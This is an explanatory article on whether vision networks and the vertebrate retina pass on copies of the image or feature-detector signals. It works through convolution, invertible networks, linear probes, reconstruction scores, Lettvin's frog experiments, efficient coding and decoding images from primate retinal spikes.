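# Feature detectors and copies of the input in vision networks

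## What counts as a copy and what counts as a feature detector

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes a picture as input and computes something about it, such as the name of an object in it. The network works in many steps, each of which produces a long list of numbers that changes with the picture. These numbers might be a copy of the picture in some form, which later steps then interpret. They might instead be the output of feature detectors, which are units that each respond strongly to one kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of fur, and weakly to others. Biologists asked the same question about eyes well before anyone asked it about trained networks, and in 1959 Lettvin and colleagues reported that a frog's eye sends its brain a signal that is already interpreted.

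"Copy" can refer to three separate claims, and whether it conflicts with "feature detector" depends on which one is meant.

### From pixels to features

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel of a grey picture holds one number for its brightness, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each pixel of a colour picture holds three, for red, green and blue. A colour picture 256 pixels high and 256 wide is therefore a list of 196,608 numbers. Six are enough to show what a network does with them. Take a single row of grey pixels, dark with a brighter bar in the middle:

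10, 10, 50, 50, 10, 10

A filter is a small set of weights that the network multiplies with a patch of the input and sums to give one response. The filter with weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Moved along the row, it gives five responses:

0, 40, 0, −40, 0

Applying one filter at every position in this way is called convolution. The responses of one filter form a channel. The units of a channel share the same weights, so Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, describe them as having the same selectivity in different places. A layer consists of all the channels the network computes in one step, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can change its response. Here it is two pixels wide. A unit in the next layer that combined two neighbouring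 responses would have a receptive field three pixels wide, so receptive fields widen with depth.

Rectification usually follows the filter and replaces every negative number with zero: f(x) = max(x, 0). The row of differences becomes 0, 40, 0, 0, 0. The unit with the value 40 is a small feature detector. It responds to a rise in brightness at one place and gives zero for constant brightness or a fall. Many convolutional networks then apply pooling, which keeps only the largest (or the average) response in a neighbourhood. Pooling by maximum over the whole row leaves 40. This pooled unit detects a rising edge anywhere in the row, and its response would be the same if the bar were one pixel further left. Giving the same response to different inputs is called invariance. In a typical convolutional network, the grid of positions gets coarser from layer to layer while the number of channels grows.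 Many networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output.

A vision transformer instead starts by cutting the image into square patches that do not overlap and turning each patch into a vector, a list of numbers called a patch token. *Sparse Model Inversion* (2025) describes the standard design, in which the network adds a code for position to every token, puts an extra "class token" in front to collect the information the final classifier uses, and passes all the tokens through layers of attention. In attention, each token takes in a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. Any patch can therefore influence any other from the first layer on.

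*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses transformers that turn each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a token of 768 numbers. A colour patch of that size also contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, so the size of the token doesn't force the network to discard anything. In contrast, SD-VAE, the image compressor used by the Stable Diffusion image generator, compresses a 256 by 256 pixel image into 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers, one forty-eighth of the original count.

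Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does at some task. In classification the task is to name the object, often on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In image-text matching, which produced the networks CLIP and SigLIP, the vector for a photograph must lie close to the vector for its caption and far from those of other captions. Self-distillation, the method of the DINO family, needs no labels. The network must match the output of a slowly changing average of its own past versions, which receives a different crop of the same picture. A masked autoencoder (MAE) receives an image with most patches missing and must fill in their pixels. SD-VAE is a plain autoencoder, in which an encoder turns the image into features and a decoder must turn the features back into the image.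 Only the losses of the two autoencoders compare pixels. A classifier's loss does not depend on whether pixel detail survives, unless the detail helps with the label.

### Three claims in one word

Calling a signal a copy of the picture can mean three things. It can be a claim about form, that the values are laid out like the pixels, with bright values where the picture is bright. It can be a claim about information, that someone could work out the picture from the signal alone, however laborious the method. Or it can be a claim about access, that a simple rule can read some property off the signal and that the rest of the network uses it. For the six pixels, different claims hold at different stages of processing.

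| Signal | Values | Form | Information about the row | Access to the rising edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10, 10, 50, 50, 10, 10 | that of the row | complete | needs a comparison of neighbours |
| First pixel and differences | 10; 0, 40, 0, −40, 0 | order kept, brightness gone | complete | direct |
| First pixel and rises | 10; 0, 40, 0, 0, 0 | order kept, brightness gone | falling edge missing | direct |
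| First pixel, rises and falls | 10; 0, 40, 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0, 40, 0 | two maps of edges | complete | direct |
| Largest rise | 40 | none | one number left | that it exists, not where |

Adding the differences one at a time to the first pixel recovers the row: 10, 10 + 0 = 10, 10 + 40 = 50, 50 + 0 = 50, 50 − 40 = 10, 10 + 0 = 10. The first pixel is necessary because a row brighter by 100 throughout has the same differences. Rectification removes the falls in brightness, so this row can no longer be recovered. A first pixel of 10 and rises of 0, 40, 0, 0, 0 fit the original row, but they also fit 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 10, 10, 50, 30, 30, 30.

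A second channel with the opposite sign keeps exactly what rectification deletes from the first. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, built this into networks by feeding every filter response x forward twice, as max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). They got the idea from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose first-layer filters tended to come in pairs of opposite sign although nobody had designed them that way. They hypothesized that the early layers learn both members of a pair to keep what rectification would otherwise erase.

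The fourth signal in the table consists of the first pixel and a set of feature detectors. Each detector ignores almost everything about the row, but together with the first pixel they preserve all of it. This six-pixel example shows that finding units that detect edges doesn't by itself show that the picture has been lost.

### What processing can do to information

Information theory puts a limit on all such steps. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how far knowledge of X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for a reader with unlimited skill. The data-processing inequality, in the form given by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, states that for any function t

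I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A signal computed from the pixels cannot contain more information about the scene, the label or anything else than the pixels do. The same is true of each later layer relative to the one before it, if shortcuts are counted as part of the layer. Likewise, a picture that a decoder rebuilds from the features contains no more information about the original than the features do. If a computation can be inverted, its output contains as much information as its input, because the input can be recovered from it. The output may still look nothing like a picture. For example, scrambling the pixels by a known rule makes the picture unrecognizable but loses no information.

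A copy is complete only with respect to a certain collection of images. Suppose every row of every image contained exactly one bar, two pixels wide. The position of the rising edge would then determine the position of the falling edge, so rectification would lose no information. Decoders use similar regularities in real photographs, so a good reconstruction can depend partly on what the decoder has learned about images in general.

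Standard networks contain steps that have no inverse, such as pooling. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) showed that a network can classify images without losing information before its final steps. Each block of the network splits the signal into halves a and b and outputs b and a + F(b), where F can be any stack of filters and rectifications. Suppose the six pixels are split into a = (10, 10, 50) and b = (50, 10, 10), and F(b) = max(b − 20, 0), which gives (30, 0, 0). F has no inverse, because every value below 20 becomes 0. But the block outputs (50, 10, 10) and (40, 10, 50), so we can compute (30, 0, 0) from the first and subtract it from the second to recover a. Instead of pooling, the network moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels. It loses information only at the end, when it averages over positions and projects the result onto the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

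A version of this network with an exact inverse and 29 million parameters had an error rate of 26.7 per cent on ImageNet, against 24.7 per cent for a standard residual network of similar size. A much wider version, with 181 million parameters, matched the standard network's error rate. So a network can classify about as well as ordinary networks without discarding the input image. These results don't show whether ordinary networks discard it.

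A network can preserve its input even if some of its steps have no inverse. Language transformers contain such steps, yet Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that these models as a whole map different texts to different internal states. They also recovered the exact input text from those states. The proof is for text, which consists of discrete symbols, and does not carry over to images as it stands.

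An inverse that exists mathematically may also be sensitive to small errors in practice. If someone misreads the difference 40 as 41, the restored row is 10, 10, 51, 51, 11, 11, so one error makes four pixels wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues found their network's inverse very sensitive to small changes in many directions, though computer arithmetic is precise enough to compute it. *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) reports that a network of 110 invertible layers recovered its small test images to within about one part in a million.

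*Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* used pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels wide. The overall distance between original and reconstruction was on the order of 10⁻⁶.

### Information that a simple reader can use

Training deep networks can be useful even though processing never adds information, because processing can make information easier to use. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted text contains all the information in the plain text, since a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. Real readers can't use that information until the text is decrypted. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a family V of permitted readers, as the amount by which the signal improves the predictions of the best reader in V. If V includes every possible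 reader, usable information equals mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. Processing can increase usable information when V is restricted. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features, which create no new information and only make existing information easier to use.

No linear reader of the six pixels' brightness can tell rows with a bar two pixels wide, anywhere in the row, from rows of even brightness. A linear reader multiplies the values by fixed weights, adds them up and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose bars of brightness 50 on a background of 10 are placed at pixels 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The average of these three rows is an even row of brightness 23⅓, so any weighted sum for the even row is the average of the sums for the three bars. If all three bars exceed the threshold, so does the even row. By contrast, the largest value across the channels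 for rises and falls is 40 for each of these bars and 0 for every even row, so one threshold is enough to separate them. This pooled signal loses the bar's position and most of the information about the row, but it makes the bar's presence easy to detect.

To test how accessible the information in a network's features is, researchers train a linear model, called a linear probe, on those features while keeping the network frozen. Zheng and colleagues report that such probes name the right ImageNet class 84.5 per cent of the time from DINOv2-B (a self-distilled transformer), 79.1 from SigLIP2-B, 68.0 from the masked autoencoder MAE-B, and about 8 from SD-VAE. Yet SD-VAE's decoder rebuilds recognisable pictures from the same features, so they must retain most of the information about what the object is, in a form that a linear probe can barely use.

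A successful probe still does not show that the network uses the property. Yang and Wang describe an experiment in which monkeys watched moving coloured dots and judged either their motion or their colour. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex carried a strong signal about the feature that was irrelevant to the current task, although that feature had little effect on the monkeys' choices. To show that a network uses a signal, one has to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

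Any claim about what a layer represents therefore depends on the procedure used to read it. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) defines what features represent as whatever a stated procedure can recover from them, regardless of what caused the features. A linear probe is one such procedure. Another is feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match a given set and can recover information that a linear probe cannot.

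### Scoring a reconstruction

When the procedure returns an image, someone has to say how close it comes. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the reconstruction with its original pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean of the squared pixel errors. The result is in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. At 20 dB the typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range, and with each additional 10 dB the mean squared error is ten times smaller.

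Suppose a decoder returns the bar intact but one pixel too far left: 10, 50, 50, 10, 10, 10. Two pixels are wrong by 40, so the mean squared error is 533 and, with M = 255, the PSNR is 20.9 dB. The even row of 23⅓ has no bar, but its mean squared error is lower, at 356, and its PSNR is higher, at 22.6 dB. *FeaTok* (2026) notes that PSNR also penalises small shifts of texture in fur and grass that people hardly notice.

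The other common score, rFID (reconstruction Fréchet inception distance), compares the reconstructions with the originals as whole sets, not pair by pair. It passes both sets through Inception-v3, an older image classifier, and measures how far apart the resulting features are, based on their averages and how they vary together. A lower score means the sets are closer. Shuffling which reconstruction belongs to which original would leave the score unchanged. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) points out that, on measures of this type, even real photographs drawn at random, with no relation to the originals, would score perfectly. The score also depends on sample size. One model in *Diffusion Autoencoders are Scalable Image Tokenizers* (2025) scored 4.14 on 5,000 images and 1.24 on 50,000, so scores from different set-ups are not comparable.

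Blau and Michaeli proved that defects in PSNR do not fully explain the conflict between the two kinds of score. Where information is missing, a decoder must guess, and the guess with the smallest average error is generally not a realistic image. Suppose a decoder knows that the background is 10 and that a bar of 50, two pixels wide, begins at pixel 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally often. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the four possible rows: 10, 20, 30, 30, 30, 20. Its expected squared error is 300, but it is a blur that looks like none of the four. Picking one of the four sharp rows at random doubles the expected error to 600, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB, but the rows it produces have exactly the same statistics as the originals.

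Real decoders show the same split. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) compares two decoders that work from identical frozen features. One reaches 23.77 dB with an rFID of 0.60, and the other reaches 22.58 dB with a better rFID of 0.30. The choice of score can also reverse a conclusion about encoders. DINOv2-B has an rFID of 0.49 against 0.62 for SD-VAE, where lower is better, and Zheng and colleagues took such figures as evidence that frozen encoders reconstruct better than SD-VAE does. But *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) also reports LPIPS, a learned distance between each image and its own reconstruction, and DINOv2-B is clearly worse on that score, at 0.255 against 0.14. The paired scores are better evidence of how much of a particular picture survives.

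Reconstruction scores measure the decoder as well as the features. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised PSNR from 27.04 to 29.13 dB by training the decoder longer and on more images, without changing the encoder. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has yet built the right decoder. The paper's results on real images also show a difference between the information features contain and what a linear probe can access. Adding together the outputs of the last 23 layers of one transformer, instead of the last two, raised PSNR from 19.44 to 27.04 dB, while linear probe accuracy hardly changed, from 85.29 to 85.24 per cent.

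## What the retina sends to the brain

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Its receptor cells, the rods and cones, respond to light, and its ganglion cells provide its output. Each ganglion cell has a long fibre called an axon, and these axons together form the optic nerve. A ganglion cell signals by firing spikes, which are brief electrical pulses of nearly equal size, so the timing and number of spikes carry the information. The brain receives visual information from the eye only through these axons, so an experimenter who records from them can compare the light that enters the eye with the signal that leaves it.

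### Four kinds of fibre in the frog

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues questioned the common assumption that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the distribution of light. Earlier experimenters had used small spots of light. H. K. Hartline had found ON fibres in the frog, which fire when a spot appears, OFF fibres, which fire when it disappears, and ON-OFF fibres, which fire briefly at both. Horace Barlow had then shown that light at the edge of an ON-OFF fibre's receptive field weakens its response to light in the middle, so the fibre seems to measure unevenness in the light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots were misleading, because a spot has an edge, size, curvature and contrast as well as brightness, and a fibre might respond to any of these.

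The frog suited the question because its vision is simple. It leaps at anything that is the size of an insect and moves like one, and it will starve when surrounded by food that does not move. It has no fovea, the small central area of sharp vision in a human eye, and its eyes do not follow objects.

The team opened a small flap of bone and placed a fine metal electrode among the fibres of the optic nerve, or among their endings in the brain. The frog's eye faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, on which one degree of the visual field measured about 3 millimetres. A magnet outside moved disks, squares, strips, dotted patterns and other objects over the inner surface. For each fibre, the team looked for the stimulus that produced the most activity, then varied its properties to find the one that mattered. The fibres fell into four groups according to the property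 they responded to.

| Fibre | Receptive field | What makes it fire | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | about 2° | a sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background, that moves in and stays | switching the general light on or off |
| Convexity detector | larger, 7° in one example | a small dark object with a curved or pointed outline, moving or newly at rest | a straight edge, or a pattern that moves as a whole |
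| Moving-edge detector | about 12° | any visible edge in motion, more so when it moves faster | an edge at rest |
| Dimming detector | about 15° | a fall in light, most strongly at the centre of the field | a rise in light, which stops the firing |

A convexity detector with a 7° field did not respond when a dark square 8° wide entered with a straight side in front, but responded well when a corner came first. Objects about half as wide as the field produced the strongest response. When Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers through the field, the fibre did not fire. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

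The fibres are tangled in the optic nerve but ordered in the tectum, the main visual area of the frog's brain. Each of the four groups ends in its own layer of the tectum, each layer contains a continuous map of the retina, and the four maps line up. When the team cut the nerve and let it regrow for about three months, the fibres returned to their old places and layers. The signal therefore keeps the layout of the picture, much as the channels of a convolutional layer do, although its values no longer represent brightness.

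Lettvin and colleagues concluded that the optic nerve carries "a language already highly organized and interpreted" rather than a more or less accurate copy of the light on the receptors. Their evidence about the form of the signal is strong. Dimming the light about 300-fold hardly altered most responses, so the firing cannot follow the brightness of the image point by point. They also have good evidence about what information is readily available to the brain, since a brain cell connected to convexity fibres would receive a ready-made signal of a small moving object.

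The experiment did not measure how much of the picture the half-million fibres preserve together. The team named each group after the quality that excited it most. They chose not to measure responses over a large range of patterns, because a moving pattern has too many independent variables. They also found a few fibres outside the four groups that fired faster when a wide area was darker. The edge detectors in the six-pixel row needed a similar separate signal about brightness (the first pixel) to make the picture complete. The team limited their interpretation to the frog.

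### From photoreceptors to ganglion cells

Lettvin and colleagues expected the cells between the receptors and the ganglion cells to perform simpler steps that combine to produce these responses. Physiologists have since worked out much of that circuit. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) sorts about 100 types of retinal neuron into five classes by their connections. Photoreceptors pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways.

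Light lowers the voltage of a photoreceptor. The cell also adjusts its sensitivity over many factors of ten to match the prevailing light, which helps explain why ganglion cells can respond in much the same way in bright and dim surroundings.

Photoreceptors excite horizontal cells, which inhibit the photoreceptors in return. Electrical junctions join neighbouring horizontal cells into a mesh, so each one's signal is roughly an average over a wide patch of the image. Their feedback subtracts part of that average from each photoreceptor's signal.

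Some bipolar cells keep the sign of the photoreceptor's signal and others reverse it. Since light lowers a photoreceptor's voltage, the sign-keeping cells respond to darkening and the sign-reversing cells to brightening. Bipolar cells come in about 12 types. In the mouse, every cone connects to ten bipolar cells, each of a different type, so the circuit processes the same point of the picture in at least ten ways at once.

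Amacrine cells receive excitation from bipolar cells and inhibit bipolar cells, ganglion cells and each other. This inhibition reaches a ganglion cell slightly later than the excitation because it crosses one more synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. A ganglion cell that receives both therefore responds only briefly to a change in light. Ganglion cells add up their inputs and turn the sum into spikes. Some amacrine cells also fire spikes, but all other retinal neurons use graded voltages instead.

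Meister summarises the circuit in one formula. Without its terms for time and for direct inhibition by amacrine cells, the response of a ganglion cell at position x is

G(x) = Σᵢ Σₓ′ wᵢ(x′ − x) · N(Bᵢ(x′))

Here Bᵢ(x′) is the response of the bipolar cell of type i at position x′, a weighted sum of the light around x′. N describes the synapse between the bipolar cell and the ganglion cell, and typically works like the rectification in an artificial network. The weights w depend on the distance and direction from x to x′ but not on x itself, so cells of one type apply the same operation everywhere. In a vision network, this would be a convolution followed by rectification and a second weighted sum. The operation is only approximately uniform. In primates, for example, receptive fields are much smaller in the fovea than in the periphery.

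If N were linear, the circuit would be equivalent to a single linear filter. With rectification and suitable bipolar filters, the same formula can in principle approximate any function of the image. Meister counts about 40 types of ganglion cell and treats each as the same circuit with different parameters.

### Centre, surround, ON and OFF

Many ganglion cells have a centre-surround filter, which compares the light in a small disc with the light in the ring around it. The horizontal and amacrine networks supply the surround. A common way to write such a filter is as the difference of two Gaussians, a narrow bell curve minus a wide one:

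K(r) = (A_c / 2πσ_c²) · exp(−r² / 2σ_c²) − (A_s / 2πσ_s²) · exp(−r² / 2σ_s²)

The distance from the centre of the receptive field is r, the widths of centre and surround are σ_c and σ_s, and their total weights are A_c and A_s. For a round spot of radius R and brightness 1, centred on the cell, adding up K over the spot gives

A_c · (1 − exp(−R² / 2σ_c²)) − A_s · (1 − exp(−R² / 2σ_s²))

With σ_c = 1, σ_s = 3, A_c = 1 and A_s = 0.9, the response is 0.34 for a spot of radius 1, 0.69 for radius 2, 0.63 for radius 3 and 0.32 for radius 5. Light that covers the whole field gives 0.10. The cell responds best to a spot about the size of its centre, nearly seven times as strongly as it does to uniform light.

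Now suppose that a straight edge divides the picture into a bright half (1) and a dark half (0). A cell two units inside the bright half gives 0.30, and a cell two units inside the dark half gives −0.20. Far from the edge, the responses are 0.10 on the bright side and 0 on the dark side. A sheet of such cells therefore exaggerates the edge and reduces the difference in brightness between the areas on either side. If the surround exactly balanced the centre, uniform areas would give no response, whatever their brightness. In this example the surround is weaker than the centre, so uniform areas give a response equal to a tenth of their brightness.

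A firing rate can't be negative, so a single cell has trouble transmitting both 0.30 and −0.20. The retina splits the signal between ON cells, which fire more when the centre is brighter than the surround, and OFF cells, which fire more when it is darker. If x is the output of the filter, an ideal ON cell transmits max(x, 0) and an ideal OFF cell at the same place transmits max(−x, 0). Subtracting the second value from the first restores x. Shang and colleagues built this pair of channels into their networks. Real cells split the signal less neatly, because many ganglion cells in mammals fire steadily even without a stimulus and can also signal a little of the opposite contrast by slowing down.

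### A channel with limited capacity

Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, estimate that there are about 10⁸ photoreceptors and 10⁶ ganglion cells, or about one optic nerve axon for every hundred receptors. The frog has about a million receptors and half a million ganglion cells, or two receptors per axon, but each ganglion cell still receives signals from many thousands of receptors, and each receptor's signals reach many ganglion cells.

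Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so the receptors' signals largely repeat each other, and the hundred-to-one ratio of receptors to optic nerve fibres does not mean that 99 per cent of the picture is lost. Efficient coding is the theory, dating back to Fred Attneave in 1954 and Horace Barlow in 1961, that early sensory cells remove this predictable structure so that a limited channel can carry more information. The theory predicts which filter is best once one has chosen a quantity to maximise (such as the mutual information between image and response), a limit or penalty (such as one on the energy used for each spike), a statistical description of natural scenes, and a form for the cells' responses.

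Any picture is a sum of striped gratings, from coarse ones with a low spatial frequency f to fine ones with a high f. In photographs of natural scenes, the amplitude of the gratings falls roughly as 1/f, so the power spectrum, which gives the squared amplitude at each frequency, falls roughly as 1/f². Most of the variation in a picture is therefore coarse. A channel that transmitted plain brightness would use most of its range for the coarse gratings and leave little for the fine ones. Whitening corrects this by amplifying each grating in proportion to f, which gives every frequency the same power at the output and removes the correlation between neighbouring points.

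In 1982, Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs described the same operation as prediction. The surround estimates the light at the centre from the light nearby, and the cell transmits only the error. In a uniform area the estimate is accurate, so the cell transmits little.

But photoreceptors are noisy, and whitening amplifies the noise along with the signal. Let the signal power be S = 100/f² and the noise power be N at every frequency. Whitening multiplies each component by 1/√S. One simple compromise is to scale each component by S/(S + N), the share of its power that is signal, before whitening, for a total gain of √S/(S + N).

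| f | Signal power S | Whitening gain | Noise power after whitening, N = 1 | Compromise gain, N = 1 | Compromise gain, N = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 0.020 |

After pure whitening, the signal has power 1 at every frequency, and at f = 20 the noise is four times as strong as the signal. The compromise gain is highest where signal and noise are equal. With little noise (N = 1), this peak is at f = 10, and the gain for the coarsest grating is only a fifth of the maximum. Like a difference of two Gaussians, this filter responds strongly to structure of intermediate size and weakly to uniform light and the finest detail. With more noise (N = 25), as in dim light, the peak moves to f = 2, and the gain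 for the coarsest grating is 80 per cent of the maximum. The best filter then has a weak surround and averages over a wide area.

Virgili and Marre credit Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich with a calculation of this type in 1992. It showed that complete whitening is not always best, and its predictions agree with the centre-surround fields physiologists have measured at different noise levels. Barlow, Fitzhugh and Kuffler had reported in 1957 that the receptive fields of cat ganglion cells change with the overall light level.

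Theorists have since added the requirement that cells fire as few spikes as possible. With this addition, the theory also explains why cells divide into ON and OFF types, why OFF cells are often smaller and more numerous, and why the centres of ON and OFF cells are spaced apart from each other across the retina. These details are good evidence for the theory because they are specific and measurable, and none of them was assumed in the calculation.

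On this account, the optic nerve carries a compressed copy of the picture. The retina recodes brightness into a different form to preserve as much of the picture as possible, whatever the picture shows. Lettvin and colleagues instead explained the frog's optic nerve fibres by what a frog needs to find, such as prey.

### Cells that respond to particular events

Several kinds of ganglion cell fit the feature-detector account better. A direction-selective cell, which Barlow and Hill described in 1963, fires strongly when something moves across its field in one direction and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way. Its selectivity depends on the starburst amacrine cell, whose branches each seem to carry out a different motion computation. The preferred speed of direction-selective cells differs between mouse and rabbit when measured in distance across the retina, but agrees when measured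 in degrees of the visual field. The rabbit's larger eye accounts for the difference, so the cells appear to be tuned to motion in the scene.

Other ganglion cells respond when a flash is missing from a regular series. According to Virgili and Marre, work from 2024 traced the correct timing of this response to an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with repeated use.

Rectification in the circuit can turn a contrast filter into a detector. Suppose a ganglion cell adds up the signals from four neighbouring bipolar cells, and fine stripes drive them with +1, −1, +1, −1. The plain sum is zero, so a linear cell would not respond. If the synapses cut off the negative values, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, and shifting the stripes by one position gives 0 + 1 + 0 + 1, which is also 2. The cell now detects texture, responding to stripes too fine for its receptive field as a whole to resolve.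 Its response is the same wherever the bright stripes fall, so its output alone no longer contains their position. Physiologists have found ganglion cells that respond to detail finer than their receptive field centres since the 1960s.

Efficient coding does not easily explain this variety of ganglion cell types. Most of its calculations assume that the cells are roughly linear, which is not true for natural scenes in either primates or rodents. Virgili and Marre, citing a 2010 review by Gollisch and Meister, note that cell types can respond alike to simple stimuli but differently to natural ones. Lettvin and colleagues had made the same complaint about testing cells with spots of light. A theory that assumes near-linear cells can therefore account for only some of the types. Using nonlinear cells instead adds so many parameters that the calculation may have several solutions, none of which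 need match the real retina.

The statistics of natural scenes also differ between animals, because an animal's eye size, posture and movements change the images on its retina. For many four-legged animals, the upper half of the visual field is mostly sky and the lower half mostly land, and the balance of centre and surround varies across the retina to match.

The compressed-copy and feature-detector accounts can both be right, for different cells and different species. Meister argues that vertebrate retinas share one circuit plan and differ in its parameters. Virgili and Marre cite counts of at least 32 functional types of ganglion cell in the mouse and 23 to 32 in the macaque. But in the macaque, four types make up roughly 70 per cent of the axons that reach the brain (Wu, Brackbill and colleagues, 2024, *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information transmitted by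 the primate retina*). These are the ON and OFF parasol cells, which have larger receptive fields and respond briefly, and the ON and OFF midget cells, which have smaller fields and respond for longer. Most of a macaque's optic nerve therefore carries local contrast at two scales and in two signs. In the frog, contrast and convexity detectors together outnumber the other two groups by 30 to 1. The frog experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much of the image a primate's retina sends to the brain.

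### Rebuilding photographs from spikes

If the primate optic nerve carries a compressed copy of the image, we should be able to rebuild the image from recorded spikes. Brackbill, Rhoades and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, laid pieces of macaque retina on a grid of 512 electrodes covering 1.8 by 0.9 millimetres. In 15 recordings from nine monkeys, they captured nearly every parasol cell above the grid, 997 ON and 1,228 OFF cells in total. They flashed greyscale photographs from ImageNet onto the retina for 100 milliseconds each and counted each cell's spikes over 150 milliseconds.

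Their decoder is linear. It assigns each cell a fixed image, multiplies that image by the cell's spike count and adds up the results. If R is the table of spike counts and S the table of pixels, the decoder is S = RW, and the weights with the smallest squared error are

W = (RᵀR)⁻¹RᵀS

On photographs not used in the fitting, the correlation between the pixels of the reconstruction and those of the original averaged 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. In the seven recordings that allowed the comparison, adding midget cells to parasol cells raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.81, while midget cells alone reached 0.73. Correlation does not change if the whole picture becomes brighter or its contrast weaker, so these scores do not measure whether the reconstruction preserves absolute brightness.

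The reconstructions kept large shapes but lost fine detail. They resembled a copy of the photograph blurred to the width of a parasol cell's receptive field more than the original (similarity of 0.91 versus 0.78). Repeated showings of the same photograph gave almost the same score, and recordings with larger receptive fields scored lower. The coarse spacing of the cells therefore limits the reconstructions more than random variation in their firing does.

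The ON and OFF cells preserved different parts of the picture. Among pixels brighter than average, the correlation was 0.57 from ON cells and 0.26 from OFF cells. Among darker pixels, it was 0.31 from ON cells and 0.68 from OFF cells. Brackbill and colleagues also tried to undo the cells' nonlinearity by taking the logarithm of the spike counts. This helped slightly with ON cells or OFF cells alone, but not with both together. This is what one would expect from an ideal ON and OFF pair, in which each half is nonlinear but the difference between them is linear. It also explains how a linear decoder can work on nonlinear cells.

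The decoder's images for single cells show how much the cells' signals overlap. When the team decoded from one cell alone, the image was 3.6 times as wide as the cell's receptive field, because a bright point in a natural scene usually has bright surroundings and the decoder fills them in. When they included the six nearest cells of the same type, the width of the cell's image fell to 1.3 times that of its receptive field, because the neighbours supplied the information about the surroundings directly.

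The referees for *Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* argued in the published peer reviews that a linear filter followed by a simple nonlinearity already predicts most of these findings. Brackbill and colleagues then simulated cells that work this way, and the simulated spikes gave reconstructions about as accurate as the real ones (0.79 and 0.78). The referees also objected that parasol cells respond to natural scenes in a strongly nonlinear way and are highly sensitive to motion. A linear decoder of still photographs could miss much of what parasol cells signal. Brackbill and colleagues agreed that moving stimuli and more complex decoders might reveal more.

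Nonlinear decoders recover more than linear ones, though the gain for photographs is modest. *Nonlinear decoding of a complex movie from the mammalian retina* (2016) reported a substantial advantage over linear decoding for an artificial movie. In *Nonlinear Decoding of Natural Images From Large-Scale Primate Retinal Ganglion Recordings*, Kim, Brackbill and colleagues (2021) applied neural networks to two of the macaque data sets, with 2,094 and 1,897 recorded units, some of which may be fragments or mixtures of cells. They split each photograph into a blurred version and the fine detail left after subtracting it. A linear decoder recovered the blurred version almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.975. For the fine detail, the correlation was 0.282 with a linear decoder and 0.360 with a neural network. Squaring these correlations shows that the decoders captured roughly 8 and 13 per cent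 of the variation in the fine detail, so both missed most of it.

For whole photographs, the linear decoder scored 0.890. Adding the network for fine detail raised the score to 0.901, and adding a final network trained to sharpen blurred reconstructions raised it to 0.912. These scores cannot be compared with the 0.76 and 0.81 from the earlier work, because the sets of cells and the scoring differed. Kim and colleagues found that the fine detail depended partly on the timing of spikes and that OFF midget cells accounted for most of the network's advantage. They could not determine how much of the missing detail was absent from the spikes and how much their decoder had failed to extract.

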